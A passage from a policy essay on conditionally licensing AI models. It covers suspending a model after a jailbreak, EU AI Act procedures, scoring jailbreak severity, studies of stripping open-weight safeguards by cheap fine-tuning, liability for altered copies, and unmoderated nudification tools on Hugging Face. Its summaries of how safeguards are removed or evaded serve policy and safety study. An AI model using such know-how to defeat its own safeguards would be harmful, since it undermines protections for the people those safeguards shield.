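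All three blocks covered the whole chatbot, although the danger came from its image tools, so users who only wanted help with an essay lost access too. Anyone determined to make fake nudes could still get around the blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location.

### The EU's written procedure

The EU wrote its procedure into law before it had to use it. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its legal duties. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk (a large-scale risk from the most capable models), the Commission can require the provider to mitigate it. It can also require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that ignores any of these requirements faces the same maximum fine as one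 that refuses to let the AI Office test its model.

Before the Commission acts, its AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. The bargain resembles Anthropic's with the Commerce Department, but it ends in a formal decision. EU law requires the Commission to give reasons for that decision and allows it to be challenged in court.

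Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that apply in EU product-safety law. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to contest it. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the measure is taken. In an urgent case the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

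A separate procedure covers AI systems, including the image generators subject to the new deepfake ban. A national authority that finds a system in breach gives the company a deadline of at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the system. Three weeks is a long time for a product that makes fake nudes on request, so the authority would often need to set a much shorter deadline.

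| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | Grok in South-East Asia | General-purpose models under EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reported jailbreak | Capability close to that of Mythos | Sexual images of real people | A breach of duties, or a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk |
| Effect on users | Everyone lost the model | The public waited for it | Users in each country lost the whole chatbot | Anything from extra safeguards to a recall |
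| Basis for return | A new classifier and promises; no published standard | More government tests; no published standard | Promises, or measures that the regulator said it had confirmed | Not stated in Article 93 |
| Time | 19 days | 13 days | About one to three weeks | Usually at least ten working days to respond before any measure |

The EU procedure handles reasons, hearings and appeals better than the American one. But Article 93 does not state what evidence would end a restriction, so a provider whose model the Commission had restricted would face much the same uncertainty as Anthropic did in June. The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, and an urgent case against a large American developer would test them much more severely than a routine case.

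### Matching the response to the failure

A graduated rule needs a way to rank failures. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and proposes to score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find it

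The Amazon technique shows why it matters how the scores are combined. On Anthropic's evidence, it scores very low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. It is also narrow, but it was simple, so it might score high on effort and perhaps on ease of discovery. If the regulator added the four scores, the technique could look moderately serious. Multiplying them would give a result close to zero, which makes more sense because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no harm, however easy it is to use.

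The companies writing this scale sell the products that will be judged by it. The first criterion also has the usual weakness of comparisons with rivals' models, so a regulator could adopt the scale but set the baseline itself.

Once jailbreaks are ranked by severity, the law could set a required response for each level. After a minor jailbreak, the developer would have to fix the flaw by a deadline, but the product would stay available. After a narrow but harmful one, the developer would have to switch off the affected function. The developer would have to suspend the whole model only after a broad jailbreak that gave attackers a large advantage.

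The middle step might have been enough in June. Fable 5 now sends blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The government could have ordered Anthropic to send every cybersecurity request there until it repaired the classifier. Programmers would have had more interruptions, but people using Fable 5 for translation or medicine would have noticed little difference. This approach only works for dangers that a filter can recognise by subject. The government would also have had to trust a simpler filter while it doubted the existing one.

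Sudden withdrawal can also make people less safe. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Some of them were using it to defend computer systems. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, quotes critics who said the order took the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Attackers could still use other models. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign staff could also exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the fault.

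The shutdown also affected allied countries, and some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch". Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Washington did not aim it at Europe, but leaves open whether the order was justified. The motive matters little to a hospital or bank abroad, which needs either notice or a fallback model. An order could require the developer to provide one or the other.

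The test for restoring permission should be as specific as the one that led to its withdrawal. An independent team could rerun the reported attack, then try several hundred variations on it. If 300 varied attempts all failed, the 3/n rule would put the safeguard's failure rate against that family of attacks below about 1%, and automated testers could run them in a day or two. The team should also measure how often the safeguard blocks harmless requests, because a developer eager to return to the market will block too much. Fable 5 came back with a classifier that interrupted more harmless coding, and no public document indicates that anyone set a limit on this.

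Harsh penalties for a reported failure can discourage people from looking for failures. A developer that might lose its main product over one narrow jailbreak has less reason to pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and its competitors have a stronger incentive to time their reports to hurt it. A fairer rule would let a developer keep its permission if it reported a failure itself and repaired it by the deadline. To prevent abuse, the rule could exclude failures the developer had known about and left unfixed.

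Emergency powers need a time limit as well. Officials sometimes have to act on incomplete evidence, so the law could let them suspend a model at once and require proof soon afterwards. For example, the suspension might lapse after 14 days unless the government persuaded a judge, in private if necessary, that the failure exceeded a published threshold. The Center for American Progress similarly wants mandatory disclosure and access to the courts whenever an administration restricts a model. A time limit could let a dangerous model return because officials prepared their case too slowly. A judge could reduce that risk by extending the suspension for a short, fixed period if the government explained what it still had to test.

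## Whether safeguards survive the release of model weights

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, and later bring it back with a new classifier, because the model ran only on servers the company controlled. The developer of an open-weight model can't do either. The model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, are public, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and alter it. A regulator who wants to permit such a model only while its safeguards work must first know which safeguards remain after the download.

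### Safeguards on the server and in the weights

Providers run filters, account checks and monitoring separately from the model, so these safeguards aren't included when someone downloads the weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model but can't make anyone use it.

The effects of refusal training and gaps in a model's dangerous knowledge remain when its weights are released. The gaps can exist because the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data or tried to suppress the knowledge afterwards (unlearning). Anyone with the weights can try to undo both safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model further, usually with far less data and computing power than the original training took.

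It is hard to tell from outside which of a model's safeguards are blocking harmful requests. OpenAI doesn't publish the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra, but it gave outside testers several variants of the model with different safeguards switched on. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every variant with the full production safeguards refused a set of requests for help with evading screening, but an early variant without the separate biological filters rarely refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all. Ordinary customers would never have noticed the weakness, but it would have mattered a great deal to anyone assessing the weights for release.

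A model's refusals of harmful requests are cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Meta model for under $200 of computing. Companies can also weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test of refusals, subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most damaging settings for each combination of model and method. It scored the altered models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test. The worst result was above 0.74 for every model, including five versions of one model that other researchers had specially hardened.

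Once one person removes a model's refusals, they can upload the modified copy for anyone to use. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. For an open-weight model, the share of attempts that get past the safeguards can jump to nearly 100% after one upload, so a threshold has to be based on the most skilled person likely to try, not the average one.

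### Early claims of tamper resistance

In 2024 Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented a training method called TAR that was meant to solve this problem. They repeatedly simulated an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusted the model so that the simulated attack would fail. They then tried up to 26 attacks, many of which the model had not met in training, and reported that the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.)

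Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the TAR team's published models. In the version of the claim they examined, the TAR team said the safeguards resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. On a four-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, the protected model scored about 25%, no better than guessing. The TAR team had reported that two of three attacks left the score at that level and the third raised it to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran the same three attacks five times each, varying only the randomness in training. The highest-scoring run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before the TAR team protected it.

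They also found that an earlier version of the protected model scored above 45% without retraining when they reformatted the questions. The TAR team's later version fixed this, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored about 5% on a school mathematics test, compared with 74% for the unprotected model.

TAR may still have made some attacks harder. But a developer who reports one run of each attack can easily miss the run that succeeds, while an attacker can keep trying. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, like those for burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

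### Keeping knowledge out of the model

Fine-tuning can quickly restore knowledge that was suppressed after a model learned it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning such knowledge at all. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some, they first removed documents containing terms associated with biological threats, which made up about one in 12 documents in the main training set. The most elaborate filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

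The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on specialist texts about the subject that had been removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the rival methods.

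The filtered models could still use dangerous information that somebody gave them. They did well on an open-book test in which each of 1,000 questions came with a passage containing the answer. A method that disrupts a model's internal handling of dangerous subjects helped counter this, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both retrained a model and supplied the passages.

It is unclear how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can easily find the information by searching, so can the person using it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that human experts search their own fields better than novices do, so a model without background knowledge might also search badly. Nobody seems to have tested this directly on large models.

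Filtering training data also appears to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. Other researchers filtered out toxic text, but their models did not consistently resist misuse better. A developer could therefore use filtering to limit a model's help with pathogens, but probably not with harassment, which takes no special knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens is not a large amount of retraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for one such run costs about $50. The difficulty of getting the text may be a better protection. Making the public collection that O'Brien and colleagues used, together with related datasets and tests, cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. This argument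 is reasonable but depends on nobody assembling and sharing the material.

### The strongest results of 2026

Rathi and Radford (2026) later made filtering more precise in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

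The figure of 7,000 measures how little the model learned, not how hard it is to teach it later. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured the later teaching. They also used medicine, and added a step to ordinary document filtering: at regular intervals during training, they used some of the removed medical documents to make the model worse at predicting such text. They then counted how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. These are the results for models with about one billion parameters:

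| Safeguard | Medical text needed, in tokens | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering, with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The 20-fold gain is impressive, and it grew with model size, from about threefold at 113 million parameters. General performance hardly suffered. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model had trained on. The count can't be compared directly with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because *Deep Ignorance* measured answers to test questions, and the suppressed model continued to do worse on medical questions beyond 2.09 million tokens. Even so, an attacker with suitable text would need very little computing power.

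Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at UK AISI, tested data filtering on protein language models, a kind of model that developers already release openly. These models learn from protein sequences and help biologists predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. The researchers trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. The filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at tasks involving viral proteins and about as good at other tasks, and the effect grew with model size.

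When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the missing proteins, almost all of the lost performance returned. The most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one advanced chip and cost $47 to $79. Larger models cost more to restore, which is encouraging, but by the usual estimate even that recovery took less than half a percent of the computing used in the original training. Many viral sequences are public, so a shortage of data protects these models much less than it might protect a language model. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights.

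### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers assumed that attackers would defeat the safeguards and tried to find out how dangerous the result would be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own best training methods to retrain the larger version of gpt-oss to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model refused almost no unsafe requests.

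They compared the retrained model with OpenAI's o3, which is available only through the company's servers. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold, which in biology means meaningful help for novices in creating known threats. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On SecureBio's tests it matched o3 on average and scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with web browsing. It did not outscore o3 on any of the hacking tests.

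OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the two questions behind the decision to release the model. The first was whether attackers could bring the model up to High capability, and OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that they could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level.

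This was a much better test than counting the original model's refusals, which had been the usual practice. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), published a month earlier, found no public sign that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models with the safeguards removed. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision. Its researchers also acknowledged that they might have underestimated the worst case, because they had relatively little specialist training data and did not train the model on the dangerous documents they had filtered out.

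The comparison with other open models probably erred in the other direction, overstating how much danger gpt-oss added, because the researchers retrained only gpt-oss.

### Two tests for a release rule

A regulator could require a durability test, in which the safeguards must survive a specified amount of retraining. Or it could assume that someone will defeat the safeguards and require a capability test, which measures what the model can do without them.

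Suppose a developer wants to release Heron, an invented 7-billion-parameter model whose training data contained no specialist text on dangerous biology. A government laboratory gives it a secret four-choice exam:

| | Durability test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| What the laboratory does first | Retrains Heron on 300 million tokens | Retrains Heron on 3 billion tokens and gives it a library of papers to search |
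| Highest score allowed | 40% | 60%, the level at which novices would get serious help |
| Heron's score | 36% | 71% |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

At the price Maiwald and colleagues estimate, retraining would cost about $50 in the durability test and about $500 in the capability test. Heron's pass would be accurate, but it would not reassure anyone who expected an attacker to have $500 and the right text to train on.

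A model can also fail a durability test but pass the capability test. OpenAI's researchers removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals, so it would have failed a test of their durability, but it passed the capability test by OpenAI's standard. A durability test alone could therefore approve a dangerous model and reject a fairly harmless one. For the gravest harms, the capability test should decide. Filtering would still help the developer, because a model passes if a determined laboratory can't restore the missing knowledge.

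The capability test is very demanding. In the earlier hypothetical example, the limit on deaths allowed a model to raise each attacker's chance of success by two percentage points if its filters failed once in 1,000 attempts. Without filters, the same limit allows a rise of only 0.002 points.

A durability test is more useful for lesser harms, where it helps to stop casual users and to keep companies from accidentally weakening safeguards. The rule would have to specify the amount of retraining, the data and tools available, and the number of runs, and it should judge the safeguard by the attacker's best run. *TamperTest* proposes tracking a model's behaviour throughout retraining to show whether a safeguard collapses at once or weakens slowly. Someone other than the developer should run the attacks. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that developers of such defences often report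 resistance to thousands of steps or more, while outside testers get past the best defences in several hundred.

The EU's rule on sexual deepfakes contains a loose durability test, since it covers only what a system can produce without "significant technical modification". It doesn't define how much retraining is significant. Legal responsibility for a modified copy is a separate question.

### Openness and the lack of a recall

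Much of the evidence on safeguards exists because developers published weights. Qi and colleagues could check TAR only because its makers had released the protected models, and O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others could study them. Open weights also increase competition, because small companies can build products without paying for the original training. They give users more control too. A hospital can keep patient records on its own computers, and a foreign bank that ran a downloaded model in June would not have lost it when Washington acted against Fable 5.

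These benefits are large, and some depend on the same loss of control that makes release risky. O'Brien and colleagues quote the first International AI Safety Report's warning that nobody can roll back all existing copies of a model once its weights are public. If someone finds a serious flaw a week later, the developer can publish a corrected version, but the old one remains available. Repair deadlines, suspensions and new tests do little about copies already on other people's computers. So a condition that should apply for as long as the product is on the market is in effect decided once, on release day.

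That decision also has to take into account that retraining will probably get cheaper and more effective while the released weights stay the same. A regulator could ask for a wide safety margin, or require the developer to offer the model through its own servers for some months before releasing the weights, which would reveal some mistakes while the developer could still correct them.

A developer could also release only part of a model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a way to train models to store knowledge of a chosen subject in designated parameters, which the developer can then remove. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this produces two models from one training run. The developer could publish the version without the dangerous knowledge and offer the full version to vetted users behind filters. In the experiments, the stripped models resisted retraining better than models with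 ordinary unlearning, although the tests used harmless subjects such as general biology.

### Risk compared with models already available

Supporters of openness argue that a regulator should count only the danger a release adds. If people can already download an equally capable model, blocking a new one deprives users of it and adds little safety. Toh and Jain note that a 2024 US government review found that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights, though it recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act. The argument is stronger when the model used for comparison is open, because that model will always be available, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model from its servers.

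For the same reason, every mistaken release permanently raises the baseline. Suppose 60% is the dangerous score on the laboratory's exam and the best open model scores 50%. If the rule allows any release within three points of the best open model, four developers could each add three points in turn and reach 62% without breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warned of this in their study and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

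The capability available in open-weight models is also rising quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the best open-weight models about a year behind the best closed ones, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) put the gap at several months. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High capability in biology, which meant it needed strong safeguards. If the gap is a year or less in biology too, open models may have reached that level by mid-2026. Filters on closed models would then protect the public from a given capability only until an open model matched it.

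No country can prevent this alone. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open-weight models. If an American or European regulator blocked a domestic release, attackers could download a Chinese model of similar ability. That justifies comparing a new model with those already available when it is well below the danger level, but not abandoning the capability limit, because once one open model crosses the limit, the comparison no longer restrains later releases. A regulator could set a fixed limit, accept such comparisons below it, and refuse releases above it until a dangerous equivalent was verifiably public. Even then, the regulator should retrain both models before accepting that they are equivalent.

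## Legal responsibility for fine-tuned copies

Suppose a regulator has approved Tern, an invented open-weight image editor, after its developer, Northam, showed that it refuses to undress people in photographs. A hobbyist fine-tunes Tern until it stops refusing and uploads the result as Tern-X. A model-sharing platform stores the file and lets visitors try it in a web browser. A small company then builds Tern-X into a paid phone app, Glimpse.

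Northam holds the only permission, but its test results are for a model that Glimpse's customers aren't using. The hobbyist has tested nothing. The platform runs Tern-X on its own computers but may not know what the model does. Glimpse's owner could add filters, but may assume that Northam's approval covers every version of Tern. If the law has no rule on modified copies, nobody in this chain has to prove that Tern-X is safe.

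### The EU's one-third rule

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model counts as a new provider, and takes over the developer's duties, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main sign of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

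Suppose Northam trained Tern with 3 × 10^23 operations, which puts the threshold at 10^23. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of publicly downloadable image models, found that people could fine-tune one to depict a particular person with as few as 20 images and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. A graphics card that performs 50 trillion useful operations a second would complete 4.5 × 10^16 in that time, less than one two-millionth of the threshold. The hobbyist would have to run the card for about 63 years to reach the threshold.

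Much more expensive changes also fall below the threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model trained with 10^25, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with at least $1 million to spend on retraining gpt-oss. If a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, $1 million buys about a fifth of the computing needed to cross that threshold.

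People who modify a model often don't know how much computing the original developer used. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes a fallback threshold for these cases. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* puts it at a third of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk.

The Commission set the threshold high so that most developers could build on existing models without heavy regulation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier who crosses it only has to document the changes and the new training data. So if the hobbyist reached the threshold after 63 years of computing, they would have to describe Tern-X but not show that it refuses anything. The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model does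 too. The modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for changes below the threshold, but reads them as implying that the original provider remains responsible. An exception may apply when the modifier markets the model under its own name. It is also unclear whether small changes count together toward the threshold. If one company made ten changes that each used 4% of the original computing, the total would be 40%, above the one-third threshold, and Orrick advises companies to keep count. If ten strangers each made one of those changes to the previous person's copy, none of them would individually come close to the threshold.

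A computing threshold is reasonable for deciding who must update a model's documents, but it is a poor guide to whether the safeguards still work. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that modifiers can raise the risk by making a model more capable or by weakening its safeguards, which takes very little computing. Because the one-third figure is only an indication and the guidelines aren't binding, the Commission could still decide that removing the safeguards from a highly capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing that took.

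### "Significant technical modification" in the deepfake ban

The EU's ban on systems without adequate safeguards against sexual deepfakes has no computing threshold, and the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover forbidden practices. Glimpse's owner sells a system that undresses people on request, so the owner needs adequate safeguards regardless of who trained the model.

Northam's position is harder to judge. The ban covers forbidden output that is foreseeable and reproducible "without significant technical modification", but the law does not define "significant". If any retraining is significant because it changes the model itself, Northam would have no responsibility for Tern-X, even if it knew that somebody would make such a copy within days. If 15 minutes of retraining on a home computer is a minor change, Northam would have to build safeguards that survive such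 fine-tuning, which no developer of a capable image model can yet promise.

The meaning of "significant modification" could also depend on who does the work. The hobbyist needed some skill to make Tern-X, but the next person only has to download it. Many people share fine-tuning as a small add-on file, called an adapter, that a user loads alongside the original model. An authority could reasonably decide that loading a ready-made adapter is not a significant modification, but Northam's compliance would then depend on which adapters strangers publish.

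Using the one-third figure to define "significant" would make things worse, because nearly all fine-tuning would count as insignificant and original developers would be legally responsible for almost every copy.

The preamble is more lenient about what happens after release. Under recital 12, what counts as a reasonable correction depends on the specific system, "including its release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". Northam can't repair copies on other people's computers, but it could replace the version it offers, warn users and ask platforms to remove Tern-X.

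The law can hardly demand an impossible recall, though excusing Northam from repairing old copies arguably rewards it for giving up control. A rival that kept its model on a server would face a heavier duty to repair it. But the allowance for open-source releases appears in the sentence on correction, not the one on prevention, so an authority could accept that Northam can't repair old copies and still ask what it tested before it released the weights.

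The hobbyist may be the hardest to hold responsible, even though the ban is meant to reach people who deliberately remove an open model's safeguards. Under the AI Act, a product is supplied on the market only if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and a model becomes a "system" only with further components, such as a user interface. Someone who uploads bare weights for free could argue that the upload wasn't commercial and that the weights aren't a system.

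| Party | Rules on general-purpose models | Sexual-deepfake ban |
|---|---|---|
| Northam | Provider of Tern, and perhaps answerable for small changes | Depends on whether cheap fine-tuning is "significant" |
| Hobbyist | Not a provider, because the change used too little computing | Probably responsible, if the upload counts as marketing a system |
| Platform | Not a provider merely because it stores the model | Unclear, especially where it runs the model itself |
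| Glimpse's owner | Not the model's provider unless it retrains the model heavily | Must have adequate safeguards |

### Routers and convertible pistols

American regulators have dealt with a similar problem with Wi-Fi routers. A router's software sets its frequencies and transmission power, so a user who replaces the software can make an approved router break the rules. Some altered devices had interfered with the weather radar that airports use to detect dangerous winds. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission required manufacturers of equipment for the 5 GHz band to prevent third parties from reprogramming it to transmit outside its approved limits. Manufacturers must describe their security measures when they apply for approval.

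The rule covered only radio settings, but FCC guidance in 2015 asked applicants how they prevented the installation of third-party software such as DD-WRT, a free replacement for a router's built-in software that many people used to get security fixes and extra features. Users and network engineers feared that manufacturers would lock the entire router, since that could be cheaper than protecting the radio alone. In November 2015 the FCC revised the guidance and said it did not want to ban open-source software.

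The router maker TP-Link nevertheless blocked third-party software on some American models. In a 2016 settlement over routers that could exceed their approved power, TP-Link paid $200,000 and agreed to look for ways to allow such software without unlocking the radio. Linksys had already worked with open-source developers to do this on some of its routers.

Router makers can lock a device's radio settings separately, but AI developers can't easily do the same because a model's dangerous and useful abilities usually share the same weights. The closest equivalent is an experimental method that trains a model to store dangerous knowledge in parameters the developer can remove. A second FCC rule is easier to apply to AI. It makes anyone who modifies an approved device without the approval holder's permission responsible for the device's compliance, even if the change is small.

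Gun laws offer a closer comparison with adapters. A small device called a switch, fitted to the back of some semi-automatic pistols, makes them fire continuously. US federal law treats the switch itself as a machine gun, so almost nobody may lawfully own one. California's AB 1127, signed in October 2025, also restricts the pistols. From 1 July 2026, it bars licensed dealers from selling certain pistols that a person can convert by hand or with common household tools.

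The California law specifies the pistol's trigger part, the kind of converter, and how easy the conversion must be for the law to apply. A manufacturer can therefore check a design before selling it. The EU could define "significant technical modification" in the same way, for example based on whether an ordinary user could produce forbidden images with an adapter already available.

Gun-rights groups sued over the California law, objecting that it denies law-abiding buyers a popular weapon because criminals misuse it with an illegal part. Open-source developers make much the same complaint about being held responsible for other people's fine-tuning. Supporters of the law can answer that banning the switch had not been enough, because switches are small, cheap and 3D-printable. The supporters' argument is stronger where a manufacturer can redesign the product cheaply. Glock, whose pistols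 were the main target, announced in October 2025 that it would discontinue many models and introduce a new series. Developers of open image models have no similarly simple redesign.

In 1982 federal officials classified certain easily converted pistols as machine guns but exempted those made before the ruling. AB 1127 restricts dealers' sales but does not require owners to hand over their guns. A stricter rule on open weights would similarly leave people with the copies they already have.

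### China's separate treatment of altered models

In China, a company's obligations depend on whether it has altered the model, not on how much computing power it used. The Cyberspace Administration of China, in its notices on approved services, limits the simpler registration to applications that directly call a model already on file. A company that fine-tunes the model is no longer using the version officials examined, so in practice it needs the full filing.

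In the invented chain, Glimpse's owner could register the app quickly if it used Northam's filed model unchanged. If it used Tern-X, it would have to file and show that the altered model met the standard. The Cyberspace Administration also requires services to display the name and filing number of the model they use. Inspectors can use these to trace an app to an approved model, although a dishonest company could display one model's number and run another.

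The distinction fits conditional permission better than the one-third rule does, because a small change can make old test results worthless. But it also covers harmless changes. A hospital supplier that fine-tuned a filed model on medical terms for a public service would need months to prepare a full filing, while a person who downloads an altered model and runs it privately doesn't have to file anything.

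### Hugging Face and the duties of hosts

A host may be the only party in the chain that a regulator can easily find. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) examined what Hugging Face, the largest host of open models, does to prevent people from making sexual images without consent. The study, written for the European non-profit AI Forensics, focused on Spaces, which are web pages where visitors can run a model without installing it. Hugging Face hosted about 1.5 million Spaces and more than 2.9 million models in July 2026.

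The researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each, and used a language model to inspect the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these had code to check the output, and none checked the prompts or uploaded images. The researchers then tested the models behind the nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces by asking each to undress an AI-generated woman. Seven did so after a plain six-word request.

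The researchers also created their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but returned only an error message. In one week, the Spaces received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, and the researchers classified 73% of them as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7%, or about 53, targeted a minor.

The 73% figure doesn't represent all use of Hugging Face. To protect privacy, the researchers did not record who sent the requests, so a few persistent people could account for many of them. Users who got an error may also have reworded their requests and tried again. Bouchaud and Semenzin call the figure a lower bound because they had not advertised the Spaces for sexual use. But new, apparently unmoderated tools may attract people whom other services have turned away, which would raise the figure. The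 code review could also have missed filters that ran outside a Space's own code.

The result for the seven models is firmer, despite the small sample, because the request was simple. The researchers did not fine-tune the models or try to get around any safeguards, so a developer could not rely on the words "significant technical modification" to excuse the output.

Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content made without explicit consent. In its July article on the study, WIRED reported that the company had not answered its detailed questions. Some pages promoting nudification services disappeared after WIRED contacted the company, though WIRED could not tell whether this was the reason. Senator Margaret Hassan's letter to Hugging Face (Joint Economic Committee, 2026) cites WIRED as also reporting that the company acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards, which it was working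 to address, but said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked what had prevented such platform-wide checks, and what role the host, the Space's operator and the model's developer each played in preventing misuse.

Bouchaud told WIRED that Hugging Face could easily filter what goes into and comes out of these systems. On 5 August, an update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can make such images. Testing an app is different from scanning everything people do with it, so the prototype doesn't disprove the company's claim. But it suggests that hosts could meet a less demanding duty, which is to test image tools when someone uploads or changes them and block those that fail.

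France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). EU law generally protects a host from liability for illegal material until the host knows about it, and prevents governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. The AI Act leaves these protections in place. A host that only stores Tern-X has a good claim to them, but the claim is weaker for a Space, where the host also supplies the computing that turns a photograph into a fake nude.

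### Choosing who should answer

Each way of assigning responsibility has a different cost and leaves out different people:

| Who answers | Main cost | Whom the rule cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer, for foreseeable changes | Some developers stop releasing weights or restrict harmless changes | Developers abroad; copies of models already released |
| Each modifier, who needs fresh approval | Long delays for harmless changes and a flood of applications | Anonymous uploaders; people who alter models privately |
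| Hosts | Constant testing, and removal of some lawful research models | File-sharing networks, uncooperative foreign hosts, private computers |
| Users alone | Victims get help only after the harm | Anonymous users and those in other countries |

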